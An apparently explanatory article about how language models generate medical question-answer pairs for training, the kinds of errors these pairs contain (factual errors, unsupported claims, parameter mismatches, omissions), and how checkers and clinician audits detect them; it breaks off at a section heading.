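# Factual errors and parameter mismatches in medical question-answer pairs written by language models for training data, and how they are detected

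## How language models produce medical question-answer pairs for training

A medical question-answer pair is a health question, usually in a patient's voice, together with the answer that a language model should learn to give. In one pair, the question is "What are warning signs of a heart attack?" The answer lists chest pressure or pain that may spread to an arm or the jaw, shortness of breath, sweating and a few other signs, and adds that symptoms can be atypical in women, older adults and people with diabetes. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote both the question and the answer for a comparison that Singh, Djurisic and colleagues (2026) published as *Invent a Dataset*.

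Developers now use language models to write thousands, and sometimes millions, of medical question-answer pairs, then train medical models on them. Some pairs contain false medical claims, and some give a different dose or patient detail from the one the developer specified. How to detect these errors depends a good deal on the input to the generator, the model that writes the pairs.

### What fine-tuning does with a pair

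A language model is a program that predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its developers first train it on a very large amount of general text. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on a narrower set of examples. In *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2026) call fine-tuning a strong general model the most effective way to build a medical model today. Training one from scratch would still require a large amount of non-medical text and would cost a lot for very little benefit.

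In supervised fine-tuning, the training program feeds the model a question and looks at the probability the model assigns to each token of the answer in the pair. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that those tokens become more probable. For a question q and an answer made of tokens a₁ to aₙ, training lowers the quantity

L = −[log p(a₁ | q) + log p(a₂ | q, a₁) + … + log p(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)]

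The sum covers only the answer tokens because, as Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues explain, the model learns only from those. The formula has no term for whether the answer is correct, so if the answer says 500 mg where 50 mg is right, training makes the model more likely to answer 500 mg.

The gain from training on generated pairs is easy to overstate. In *SAGE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 10,000 generated pairs, and its average score on five medical benchmarks rose from 26.15% to 68.12%. But the ordinary chat version of Qwen3-4B scores 62.54% with no extra medical training, and fine-tuning the base model on only the 1,000 existing pairs that Li and colleagues started from raises its score to 63.40%. Most of the gain probably comes from learning to answer exam questions at all. The Aloe models, which Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues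 trained on a mix of curated and generated data, scored 0.1 to 3.4 points higher on multiple-choice tests than the chat versions released by the original models' makers.

### Why developers generate pairs

Privacy is the first reason to train on generated consultations instead of real ones. A real consultation is protected health information, and removing the identifying details is costly and imperfect. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, also cite scarcity, since the carefully annotated public collections of consultations contain only tens to a few hundred encounters and cover mostly primary care. Rare diseases hardly appear in them, but a language model can write cases of a rare disease as easily as cases of a common one.

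Generating examples with a language model also saves experts' time. According to Nazar's (2025) tutorial for clinicians, *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset*, a fine-tuning set usually needs at least a few thousand or tens of thousands of examples. For MedInstruct-52k, one of the sets Nazar describes, experts curated 167 examples and GPT-4 expanded them to more than 52,000.

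For a few years, developers have used language models to write medical question-answer pairs as training data. *Coexistence of AI Nurse and AI-Simulated Patient in Nursing Education* (2026) traces medical dialogue models back to ChatDoctor, which its developers fine-tuned on patient-doctor conversations in 2023.

### Writing from memory

The simplest method is to prompt a language model for question-answer pairs with an instruction and perhaps a few example pairs. All the medical content in the output then comes from what the model learned in its earlier training.

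Singh and colleagues gave each model a two-sentence request for medical question-answer pairs covering diagnoses, treatments, drug explanations and healthcare roles, with no examples or documents. They collected 20,000 pairs from each generator, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The request specified an "expert-generated response" to each question, though no expert took part. In each call, they asked for as many pairs as would fit in one reply, because calls for a single pair kept returning nearly the same one. Even so, across the eight subjects in the comparison, 6% to 19% of the questions in samples of 2,000 were exact duplicates.

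Training on these generators' data gave poor results. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on each medical dataset and had Gemini 3.1 Pro rank the models' answers to real-world medical questions. Gemini ranked the untuned Llama first on 25% of questions and the version tuned on Claude Opus 5's pairs first on 9%. The version ranked first most often, at 54%, was tuned on data from a product sold by the researchers' own company, Adaption, so that part of the result deserves some caution. A model's ranking also doesn't measure factual accuracy.

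When a model writes a question-answer pair from memory, the checker has no source text to compare it with. GLM-5.3, for example, wrote an answer on diagnosing hypertension that cites the 2017 guidelines of two American heart associations and defines stage 1 as a systolic pressure of 130–139 or a diastolic pressure of 80–89. The request did not include the guidelines, so the checker has to find them, ask a clinician, or use another model.

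Researchers use the word *hallucination* loosely for fluent statements from a model that are factually wrong or lack support in the text it received. Li and colleagues give an example that Qwen3-4B generated with CoT-Self-Instruct, a method in which the model writes questions from memory and a few sample questions. A 32-year-old man has sudden, sharp pain and numbness in his hand after sleeping with it bent, and the question asks which type of nerve fiber is involved. The generated answer is C fibers, with an explanation that they transmit slow, dull, aching pain and that this is consistent with the sharp pain described. Sharp pain travels along A-delta fibers, which are not among the four options, so the question has no correct choice. A model trained on this pair learns a wrong answer and the faulty reasoning for it.

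### Writing from a source passage

A developer can instead give the generator a passage and ask it to write a question that the passage answers, along with the answer. Gorugantu, Nauman and colleagues (2025) did this in *AyurParam* for Ayurveda, the traditional medicine of India. They collected about 1,000 books, some 150,000 pages in Sanskrit, Hindi, Marathi and English, and ran the scans through text-recognition software. The generator, mainly Qwen-3 235B, wrote pairs from the cleaned passages. They instructed it to derive every answer from the passage alone and to cite the words that supported it.

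The result was about 4.75 million pairs, or more than thirty per page, too many for anyone to read. Ayurveda practitioners reviewed pairs from sampled pages of ten books and found over-generalization, hidden assumptions and reasoning that the passage did not support. The team used these findings to tighten its instructions. A generator can therefore go beyond its source even when the prompt includes the source and strict instructions to stay within it.

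*MIRIAD* (2025) applied the same approach to mainstream medicine. It split 894,352 research papers into passages of up to 1,000 tokens and used GPT-3.5-Turbo, by then an old OpenAI model, to write self-contained question-answer pairs from each passage. The finished corpus holds 5,821,948 pairs.

When a model writes pairs from a source passage, a checker can compare each answer with that passage, and a program can do part of the work. Gorugantu and colleagues used software to measure how much the wording of each answer overlapped with the passage, and sent only the doubtful cases to a model or a practitioner. But an answer can match its source exactly, such as a classical Ayurvedic text, and still be false by current medical knowledge. A digit that the text-recognition software misread will also pass, because the pair and the passage will contain the same wrong digit. The comparison also requires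 the passage, so if a developer publishes only the pairs, they are no easier for later checkers to verify than pairs written from memory.

### Writing from a list or a record

The third route starts with structured data, such as a table row, a list of symptoms or the fields of a patient record. The developer sets the facts, called parameters, such as an age, a drug, a dose or a laboratory value, and the language model puts them into words.

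In *MedChat*, Ruhland, Bahcivan and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a chatbot that takes a patient's history before the doctor arrives and runs entirely on a clinic's own hardware. They combined three public datasets into 10,080 entries, each matching a set of symptoms to a disease. For each entry, Llama-3.1-70B wrote a conversation of up to 1,500 tokens between a patient and a virtual physician, following written guidelines on tone and on how to ask questions. None of the dialogues contained a real patient's words. The team deleted physician turns that contained no question, mostly filler such as "Noted", and fine-tuned the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on the resulting dialogues. The larger model needs about 140 GB of graphics memory, far more than a typical clinic has.

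In these dialogues, unlike in ordinary pairs, the physician mainly asks and the patient answers, but the checking problem is the same. A checker can confirm that the conversation mentions the listed symptoms and fits the listed disease. But the entries contain no doses and little about the patient beyond the symptoms and disease. Any age or date of onset in a dialogue came from the generator, so a checker can't verify it against the list.

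Richer records allow stricter checks, because where the right answer is the content of a field, a program can look for that content in the pair. Nazar describes MIMIC-Instr, a set of 400,000 pairs from a large American database of hospital records. For 350,000 of them, more than 100 templates turned fields such as diagnoses and treatments into question-answer pairs, which GPT-3.5 then paraphrased. The other 50,000 came from discharge summaries, so they are passage-based.

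Apartsin and Aperstein recommend keeping the parameters as structured data alongside the finished text, and say that fixing a parameter in the prompt does not guarantee that the text will reflect it. In one of their studies, GPT-4o-mini wrote about 3,000 messages from women recovering from a caesarean section, with the severity of each case set in advance. They write that the agreement between the intended severity and the resulting message still needs validation.

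### SAGE, a mixture of routes

Li and colleagues designed SAGE for hospitals that cannot send data to an outside company and have no large library of clean documents. SAGE instead uses Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), the vocabulary that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index research papers. Each heading comes with a short definition.

The program starts from 1,000 existing exam-style pairs and extracts the MeSH terms from their questions. For a single term, it gives Qwen3-4B the term, its definition and an angle such as pathology, and prompts it to write a multiple-choice question with reasoning and an answer. For a group of terms, it provides the terms and two sample questions, without definitions, and prompts the model to write a new question that connects the terms. Qwen3-4B then answers each new question three more times, and the program keeps the pair if the original answer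 matches the majority. Terms that first appear in an accepted question are used to generate questions in the next round. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a gap in its knowledge can give the same wrong answer every time, so the majority vote can miss the error.

A checker can compare a single-term pair with a definition, but a multi-term pair comes with only a few words to check it against. In one multi-term pair that Li and colleagues present as an example of the method working, the question describes a woman with a two-week history of forearm pain, but the answer calls her pain chronic, a word clinicians generally reserve for pain lasting three months or more.

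In the benchmark comparison, models trained on memory-based pairs averaged between 54% and 64%, while models trained on passage-based pairs averaged between 46% and 50%, despite having up to 23 times as many pairs. The benchmarks reward exam reasoning, and the passages were MeSH definitions, which yield short, simple questions, so the lower scores don't show that using passages makes the medical content worse. Short sources don't fully explain the gap, however, because switching one passage-based method to research abstracts raised its score by less than a point. When Li and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, grade generated samples directly, the passage-based method Wrap did well on factual accuracy but badly on depth of reasoning. ScaleQuest, which works from memory, reasoned moderately well but made factual errors.

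### How common each way of generating is

*A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined 59 peer-reviewed studies published between 2020 and April 2025. Researchers prompted an existing model in 44 of the studies (74.6%), fine-tuned a generator first in 12 (20.3%), and used a specialized model in 3 (5.1%).

These categories do not match the three routes, since a prompt can contain a passage, a record or neither. Two of the review's narrower counts match more closely. Researchers prompted with instructions and no examples in 17 studies (28.8%), and retrieved outside documents or facts to ground the text in only 7 (11.9%). The review also covers all kinds of synthetic biomedical data, from hospital tables to colonoscopy images, and lists question answering as a task in just nine studies. It is therefore best used as a rough guide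 to practice up to early 2025, when researchers usually prompted a commercial model such as GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and rarely grounded the output in a source.

### The same pipelines make test sets

Developers also use generated cases to test models. Apartsin and Aperstein describe a benchmark in which GPT-4o-mini turns entries from a table of 132 symptoms and 41 diseases into simulated patients. Each patient reveals all, 80% or 50% of the symptoms, and the model under test has to ask good questions and name the disease. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues* (2026) fills a prompt template with vital signs, complaints and urgency ratings from real emergency records, and uses the resulting nurse-patient dialogues to test how well a model judges urgency.

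Errors in test items cause graders to mark correct answers wrong or accept incorrect ones. This harm differs from that of errors in training pairs, but both kinds of error arise in the same way. Some clinician audits examine test items, and their findings are therefore relevant to training pairs produced with a similar generator and prompt.

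## The kinds of error and how each arises

A question-answer pair can be medically wrong or misstate the text it came from. Either error can occur without the other, so a method that detects one can miss the other.

A *factual error* is a statement that is false by current medical knowledge, whatever the source contains. An *unsupported claim* is a statement that the source neither contains nor implies, though it may well be true. A *parameter mismatch* is a specific detail, such as a weight, dose, unit or date, that differs from the source or the developer's instructions to the generator, or that differs between the question and the answer. An *omission* is a fact in the source that a safe answer needs but the pair leaves out.

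### One leaflet and five bad pairs

This example is invented and is not dosing advice. A leaflet for a children's fever medicine gives the dose as 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, with at most four doses in 24 hours. A 12 kg child can therefore have 15 × 12 = 180 mg per dose, and no more than 720 mg in 24 hours. A developer gives a language model the leaflet and the child's weight, and asks it to write a parent's question and the answer. In a correct pair, the parent asks how much to give a 12 kg toddler, and the answer is 180 mg, up to four times in 24 hours.

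Suppose the answer adds that the medicine clears ear infections. This is a factual error, because the medicine only lowers fever and eases pain. It is also an unsupported claim, because the leaflet doesn't mention ear infections.

Suppose the answer instead warns that some cold remedies contain the same drug, so the parent should not give both. The warning is true, and a pharmacist would probably welcome it, but the leaflet doesn't mention cold remedies either. A checker that uses only the leaflet would flag both the warning and the ear-infection claim, and couldn't distinguish between them.

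In another pair, the generator swaps two digits and writes 21 kg instead of 12 kg in the parent's question, but the answer stays at 180 mg. The right dose for a 21 kg child is 315 mg. At 180 mg, the child gets 8.6 mg/kg, a little over half of what the leaflet recommends. A program that only looks for "180 mg" in the answer will pass this pair. The opposite error, where the question keeps 12 kg and the answer gives 315 mg, is worse because the child gets about 26 mg/kg, a 75% overdose.

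A pair can also leave out the limit of four doses a day. Every remaining sentence in the answer is true and supported by the leaflet. But a parent who repeats the dose every four hours will give six doses in a day, a total of 1,080 mg, when the maximum is 720 mg.

Finally, the leaflet itself may be out of date. If the current guideline has cut the dose to 10 mg/kg, the right answer is 120 mg, and the 180 mg in the pair is a factual error even though it matches the leaflet.

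| | The leaflet supports it | The leaflet does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| True | 180 mg for a 12 kg child, from a current leaflet | Some cold remedies contain the same drug |
| False | 180 mg for a 12 kg child, from an outdated leaflet | The medicine clears ear infections |

This table sorts single statements, so the swapped weight and the missing limit don't fit in it. A missing limit is an omission, and a reader can tell that "180 mg" is wrong for the 21 kg child only by reading the answer together with the question.

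### Where researchers draw the line

*Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks* (2026) describes question-answer pairs built from passages in public-domain textbooks, with a penalty for any addition the passage does not support. That rule is reasonable for testing whether a model sticks to a text, but it is too crude for cleaning training data on its own, because a developer who followed it would delete the cold-remedy warning and keep an old textbook's errors.

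*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a study of answers based on European heart guidelines, sorts errors more carefully. The researchers audited 606 claims that an automatic verifier had rejected, and grouping the repeats left 160 distinct claims. Claims that differed in even a single number were kept separate. The auditors then separated true hallucinations from verifier mistakes, claims that rest on a source outside the collection, and claims that match a different version of the guideline. Each of these needs a different repair, which a single count of "hallucinations" would have hidden.

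*MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test set of Chinese medical texts that includes 1,058 texts with exactly one error each. Just over half of the errors are conceptual, 22% concern terminology and 11% concern time. One text lists "intermittent cardiac arrest" among the symptoms of varicose veins. That error is easy to spot, but the team had filtered the collection for difficult cases, and even three medical professionals averaged a recall of only 66% at locating the errors. The texts came from encyclopedias, question pages and forums, so these percentages describe a curated test, not what a generator typically gets wrong.

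### Other names for a parameter mismatch

"Parameter mismatch" is not a settled term, and anyone searching the literature will need several others.

The closest equivalent is a value mismatch, or value error. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) formally defines it for comparing a summary with a patient's record. If both refer to the same entity and attribute but the values differ, the program reports an error. For the leaflet, the entity is the medicine, the attribute is the dose for a 12 kg child, and the values might be 180 mg and 315 mg. A separate rule, called a presence failure, covers a fact in the record that is missing from the summary, which is close to an omission.

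A number in an answer is an unsupported claim, not a parameter mismatch, if the source has no figure to compare it with. For example, an answer might include the claim that the fever will drop within 20 minutes when the leaflet gives no time for this.

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes a "feature extraction error" in which GPT-4 seems to have used a patient's hemoglobin value as the albumin value, producing a figure no living patient could have. The paper lists calculation errors separately, such as code that counts one component of a coma score twice. The distinction matters because a checker that only compares inputs will miss a calculation error made with correctly copied inputs. The paper also describes a question that has no right answer because it applies a formula that corrects sodium for high blood sugar to a patient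 whose blood sugar was low.

The heart-guideline audit has an error type called "numeric threshold", for a wrong or shifted cut-off, dose or boundary, and another called "population scope", for a correct statement applied to the wrong group of patients. For example, if the leaflet's dose applied only to children over three months and the answer gave it for any baby, the answer would have a population scope error even though all its numbers were right.

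"Prompt-adherence failure" can refer to errors unrelated to medical details. Warner, LeDue and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic patient and interview transcript creator*, had one copy of Llama 3.3 70B interview another copy that played a psychiatric patient. They attempted 100 sessions and counted 10 as full prompt-adherence failures, in which the interviewer model either never produced the marker that ends the session or stopped too early. In a milder failure, a model printed its step-by-step reasoning along with its reply. They did not count replies that contradicted the patient's profile, and the system had no automatic check for them, so the 10% figure should not be used as a rate of parameter mismatches.

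A mismatch count would have needed care anyway, because the developers encouraged the patient model, in its instructions, to be occasionally vague and mildly contradictory so that the patient would seem realistic. If the patient gives two different dates for the start of a symptom, the contradiction may be intentional.

### The CuraView and StethoLM categories

Two published sets of error categories show how much depends on what the checker compares. Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *CuraView*, check single sentences in hospital discharge summaries against the patient's record. They define seven types of error:

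- a wrong diagnosis, such as tuberculosis for pneumonia;
- a wrong medication or dose, such as aspirin 325 mg for 81 mg;
- a wrong test result, such as a blood glucose of 196 mg/dL for 96;
- a wrong vital sign or other measurement;
- a wrong time, such as "last week" for "yesterday";
- a reversed negation, such as "history of diabetes" for "no history of diabetes";
- an invented fact, such as an appendectomy that never took place.

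They also grade the evidence for each sentence. E1 means explicit support in the record, E2 indirect support, E3 no support and E4 a direct contradiction. In their example of E2, a sentence calls a patient diabetic, but the record shows only long-term use of metformin, a diabetes drug, and no diagnosis of diabetes. The prescription makes diabetes a fair guess but doesn't confirm it, because doctors also prescribe metformin for other conditions.

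In *StethoLM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used models such as GPT-4o to write 77,027 training pairs from the labels on 16,125 recordings, mostly of heart sounds, lung sounds and coughs. One of the researchers with clinical training reviewed 70 pairs, ten for each of seven tasks. Of these, 56 were accurate, 11 added plausible medical interpretation that the labels did not support, 2 added a sound that was not in the labels, and 1 contradicted the labels.

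| Kind of error | Ye and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | No type of its own; the record is the standard | No category of its own; the labels are the main standard |
| Unsupported claim | Invented fact (E3) | Acoustic hallucination; clinical over-elaboration |
| Parameter mismatch | Wrong medication, test result, measurement or time (E4) | Contradiction, if the labels contain the detail |
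| Omission | None | None |

Neither set covers omissions, because using either one means taking a statement in the generated text and looking for its support. To find an omission, a checker has to start from the source and work out what the answer should have included.

The categories can also overlap. One label in the StethoLM data is "crackles", and the generated answer explains severe pneumonia by "coarse crackles" and fluid in the lungs. The reviewer classed this as over-elaboration because of the added explanation. But "coarse" describes a sound quality that is not in the label, and doctors treat coarse and fine crackles as different findings. The pair could just as well have been classed as an acoustic hallucination, which would have raised that count from 2 to 3. With so few cases, the counts per category are only a rough guide to how common each error is.

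### Memory and elaboration

Even when a generator has a source in its prompt, the probability of each next token also depends on what it learned in training. If most of its training text gives the toddler dose of the fever medicine as 120 mg, "120" may remain the most likely number after "give your toddler", even when the prompt specifies 15 mg/kg and a weight of 12 kg, which makes 180 mg. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) reports the related finding that retrieval (looking up documents and adding them to the prompt) helps less when the model has difficulty reconciling the retrieved text with its internal knowledge.

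Details that a model adds from memory are usually plausible, which makes them hard to spot. In one of the two StethoLM pairs with an invented sound, the label contained wheezing and the generator added rhonchi, a lower-pitched sound that often accompanies it. A model that learned an earlier edition of a guideline may also reproduce an outdated threshold. If instead the leaflet is old and the model has learned the newer dose, overriding the leaflet produces a pair that is true but not supported by the leaflet.

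In elaboration, the generator adds details that the source doesn't contain, without contradicting it. Developers often prompt for this unintentionally. One of Wang and colleagues' prompts supplies only the diagnoses for two recordings and asks for question-answer pairs that compare them, giving a question about the "key acoustic difference" as an example. The generator has no information about the sounds, so it has to infer them from the diagnoses. In the review, over-elaboration was most common in differential diagnosis, the task of listing the conditions that could explain a finding, where it affected 3 of 10 pairs, compared with 1 of 10 for detecting a sound.

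Training a generator to write well doesn't stop it from straying from its source. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports an experiment outside medicine in which researchers trained a model to rewrite documents. Without this training, 34.8% of the model's reformatted documents were faithful to the originals. Rewarding quality alone raised the figure to 55.0%, and rewarding both quality and faithfulness raised it to 96.1%. In a separate test on rephrasing, the quality reward alone made the output less similar to the original.

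### Details lost in long or cut passages

Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, had three small open models rewrite 4.6 million hospital notes. The models were given each full note and only had to improve its prose, which should be one of the easiest generation tasks.

For 25 of the notes, Liu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 to split the original and the rewritten text into single facts and to compare them. They calculated two figures:

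precision = share of facts in the rewritten note that the original supports

recall = share of facts in the original that the rewritten note supports

Low precision suggests unsupported claims, and low recall suggests lost details. Llama-3.1-8B had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.59. On the five longest notes, each over 2,000 words, its precision was still 0.90 but its recall fell to 0.31, so more than two-thirds of the facts were missing. Mistral-7B did much better on the same five notes, with a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.72.

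Cutting long notes into pieces can improve recall. With pieces of about 150 words, Llama's recall on the long notes rose from 0.31 to 0.79, but its precision fell from 0.90 to 0.87. The average number of facts per note also rose, from 101 to 297, so the number of unsupported facts in a long note went from roughly 10 to roughly 39. The model often lacked context that was in another piece, and filled the gap with something plausible. These figures come from five notes and an automatic judge, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than their size.

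The leaflet can also be split so that the dose per kilogram is at the end of one piece and the four-dose limit is at the start of the next. A generator that is given only the first piece will either leave out the limit or make one up. Warner and colleagues faced a similar constraint in their psychiatric interviews. Their models were given only the current block of questions and a short summary of what came before, and the team warns of gaps in coherence between blocks.

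A question-answer pair about the dose can safely leave out the leaflet's advice on storage, but recall counts that omission the same as a dangerous one, so it overstates the danger. Lost details do matter for any use that depends on them. Liu and colleagues trained models to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, and rewritten notes worked about as well as the originals. When the task was to assign diagnosis codes from about 8,000 options, rewriting whole notes lowered F1, which combines precision and recall, by 4% to 10%. When a model rewrote its own output five times, the coding score kept falling. A pipeline that writes a pair, paraphrases it and then polishes the style may be losing details at each step.

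One of the researchers, who has a background in medical informatics, also sorted examples of the false claims by cause. The most common was misreading the context. In one rewritten note, occupational therapy cleared a patient for discharge, when in fact physical therapy had. In another, a current smoker became a former one. The mistakes with numbers are typical parameter mismatches. In one note, a blood pressure of 142 became a breathing rate of 142 per minute. In another, the model combined a breathing rate of 18 with a misquoted oxygen level to make a blood pressure of "18/97". Shorthand seems to have caused many of these mismatches, since emergency notes often list vital signs as a row of unlabeled numbers. The digits in such a claim mostly appear in the source, so a program that only searches for them will approve it.

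### Omissions and inventions in EMSDialog

Wrong details in generated text do not always come from the language model. In *EMSDialog*, Ge, Murtaza and colleagues (2026) generated 4,414 conversations among ambulance crews, patients and bystanders from real ambulance reports and measured each component's errors separately.

In their system, an extractor uses fixed rules and a medical vocabulary to pull the medical concepts out of a report. A language model, Qwen3-32B, plans the conversation and then writes it. A checker extracts the concepts from the conversation, compares them with those from the report, and sends the model a list of missing or new concepts. The model revises the conversation until the list is empty. The team annotated the concepts by hand in 43 reports, one for each diagnosis in the set, and used these annotations as the standard.

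| Component | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor | 74.26 | 62.29 |
| Language model, planning in a single pass | 98.41 | 71.68 |
| Checker, finding invented concepts | 81.52 | 86.00 |
| Checker, finding missing concepts | 83.74 | 85.23 |

To measure the language model's errors separately from the extractor's, Ge and colleagues gave the model the hand-annotated concepts and had it write one plan per report. Only 1.6% of the concepts in the plans were not in the reports, while 28.3% of the concepts in the reports were missing from the plans. So the model omits far more than it invents. Physicians who reviewed the synthetic patient records in *Patient-Zero* (2025) also complained mostly of minor gaps, such as a record with no description of fever, and seldom of contradictions.

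But the pattern depends on how the developer sets up the task. Ge and colleagues also had the same model write conversations directly from the reports, with no concept list, plan or checker. By the human annotations, these conversations had a precision of 67.69% and a recall of 64.71%, meaning that about a third of their concepts were not in the report and about a third of the report's concepts were missing. The finished EMSDialog conversations, made with all three aids, reached 91.06% and 82.80%, and their errors were mostly omissions.

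The extractor was the weakest component, missing more than a third of the concepts. The checker relies on the same extractor, so if the extractor misses an allergy in the report, the checker can't detect that the conversation leaves it out. The checker's figures probably overstate its performance for the same reason. Ge and colleagues tested it by planting ten invented and ten missing concepts per report, starting from the concepts the extractor had already found.

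A second checker, a language model, flagged style problems in the conversations. Human reviewers upheld 77.02% of these flags. Of the rest, 56.9% were for something the style rules allowed, 27.3% identified a real fault but cited the wrong rule, and 15.8% cited a rule that the model had hallucinated.

### Instructions not followed

Apartsin and Aperstein warn that generated text may not match a parameter set in the prompt. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) provides examples from radiology. Researchers told a model to insert specified types of error into X-ray reports, and clinicians checked the results. Asked for a negation error, the model changed "In comparison with" to "Compared with". Asked for an error of size, it changed "Normal heart" to "Normal heart size". Asked to omit the location from a report on a catheter's position, it returned the text unchanged.

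In each case, the label records what the developer requested, not what the model did. The same problem arises when a developer asks for a pair about a 21 kg child and receives one about a 12 kg child. The pair may be flawless on its own, with 12 kg in the question and 180 mg in the answer, so the mismatch can be found only by comparing the pair with the request.

A language model may need several attempts to correct its output even when a program identifies each fault. In EMSDialog, the plans and first drafts needed an average of 4.3 rounds to satisfy the rules on concepts and topics. A pipeline that generates each pair only once doesn't include this correction.

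### Severity is a separate measurement

The most frequent kind of error isn't necessarily the most dangerous. In the StethoLM review, over-elaborations outnumbered contradictions by 11 to 1, but most of the added explanations were medically sound. Asgari and colleagues, cited by Ye and colleagues, had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences from clinical summaries. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and omissions in 3.45%. They classed 44% of the hallucinations as critical, so about 0.65% of all sentences contained a critical one. Omissions were more than twice as common as hallucinations, but critical omissions outnumbered critical hallucinations only if more than about 19% of omissions were critical.

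Kim and colleagues record the type and risk of each error separately. In their annotation tool, a physician highlights a passage, selects the type of hallucination, and assigns a risk level from 0 (no risk) to 5 (catastrophic). The swapped weight might get a much higher score when it nearly doubles a dose of fever medicine than when it halves the dose, though the type of error is the same.

Physicians can't rate millions of pairs, so an automatic measure of risk would be valuable. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposes one that looks for language a patient might act on: instructions to start or stop a treatment, prohibitions, doses, advice on whether to seek urgent care, high-risk drugs such as insulin, and overconfident statements. Each phrase p in category k has a weight w, set by hand, which is higher for "don't see a doctor" than for a general mention of urgency. For an answer x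 with a length of |x| tokens, the score is

RSHS(x) = [Σₖ Σₚ wₖ,ₚ · n(p, x)] / [1 + log(1 + |x|)]

where n(p, x) indicates whether the phrase occurs in the answer. The division keeps long answers from scoring high merely because they are long. Doshi adds a second measure, the similarity in meaning between question and answer, to pick out risky advice that has little to do with what the patient asked.

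Doshi states that the score does not measure correctness. In the leaflet example, the answer "180 mg, at most four times in 24 hours" gets the same score whether the question is about a 12 kg child or a 21 kg child. If the generator drops the four-dose limit, the score can even go down, because the score counts language such as dose limits. It could help a developer decide which pairs a clinician should read first, but it doesn't measure how serious an error is.

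The evidence behind it is also thin on doses. Doshi mainly tested three sizes of FLAN-T5, a family of small, older models, on 200 invented patient questions. The largest gave treatment instructions in 31% of its answers and urgency advice in 33.5%. None of the three mentioned a dose, so the study did not test the part of the score most relevant to the fever medicine.

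## Clinician audits and the error rates they found

The most direct way to estimate how many generated pairs are faulty is to have clinicians check a sample and apply its error rate to the whole dataset. Published figures range from under 5% to about 80%. Much of that variation comes from how the auditors chose the pairs and what they counted as a fault.

### How an audit works

The auditors first draw a sample, which can be random, with every pair equally likely to be chosen, or stratified. For a stratified sample, they sort the pairs into groups, such as doses and general advice, and draw some from each so that they don't miss a small but risky group. To estimate the overall error rate, they then have to weight each group's rate by its share of the dataset. Suppose 10% of the pairs concern doses and 20% of those are faulty, while 2% of the other pairs are. The true rate is 3.8%, but an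 auditor who reads 100 pairs from each group and combines the results without weighting them will get about 11%.

Reviewers also need the passage or record that the generator had, because without it they can judge whether a claim is true but not whether the source supports it. They also need a rubric, a written guide to what counts as a fault. *SafeMed-R1* (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2026) gave physicians a rubric that fails a pair if it contains a clear medical error, misses the question, is too vague, or has more than one correct option. Practice also helps. In *Synthetic Patient–Physician Conversations Simulated by Large Language Models* (Haider, Prabha and colleagues, 2025), three reviewers scored three pilot transcripts and discussed the results before starting the main review.

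In independent double review, two clinicians judge the same pair without seeing each other's verdict. The share of identical verdicts makes them look more reliable than they are, because most pairs are sound and both reviewers will pass most of them. Suppose each of them flags 10 of the same 100 pairs, and 5 of these are the same. They agree on 90 pairs (5 that both flag and 85 that both pass), but two people flagging 10 pairs each at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

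κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, pₑ = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Reviewers can have a high reported kappa without agreeing on which pairs are bad. *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks* describes a review of 5,543 pairs that Llama-70B-Instruct wrote from textbook passages for a test set called ClinIQLink. About 45% of the pairs had a second, independent reviewer. For labels of whether a pair was valid, the paper reports an average weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.92, but an average of only 0.23 for Fleiss' kappa, a version that works for any number of reviewers. The 0.92 is almost exactly the average one gets by scoring each agreement +1 and each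 disagreement −1, with no correction for chance. The two reviewers disagreed on only 15 of 410 short-answer pairs, but Fleiss' kappa for those pairs was −0.019. With those counts, the formula gives that value only if the reviewers never rejected the same pair.

Audits also need a way to handle disagreements between reviewers. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) describe BRIE, a set of questions about hospital records, in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*. They brought in a third physician when the first two disagreed about whether a question was clinically relevant. Ding and colleagues sent difficult items to an expert panel and removed or rewrote those on which the panel couldn't agree.

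### Two hundred pairs from a German hospital

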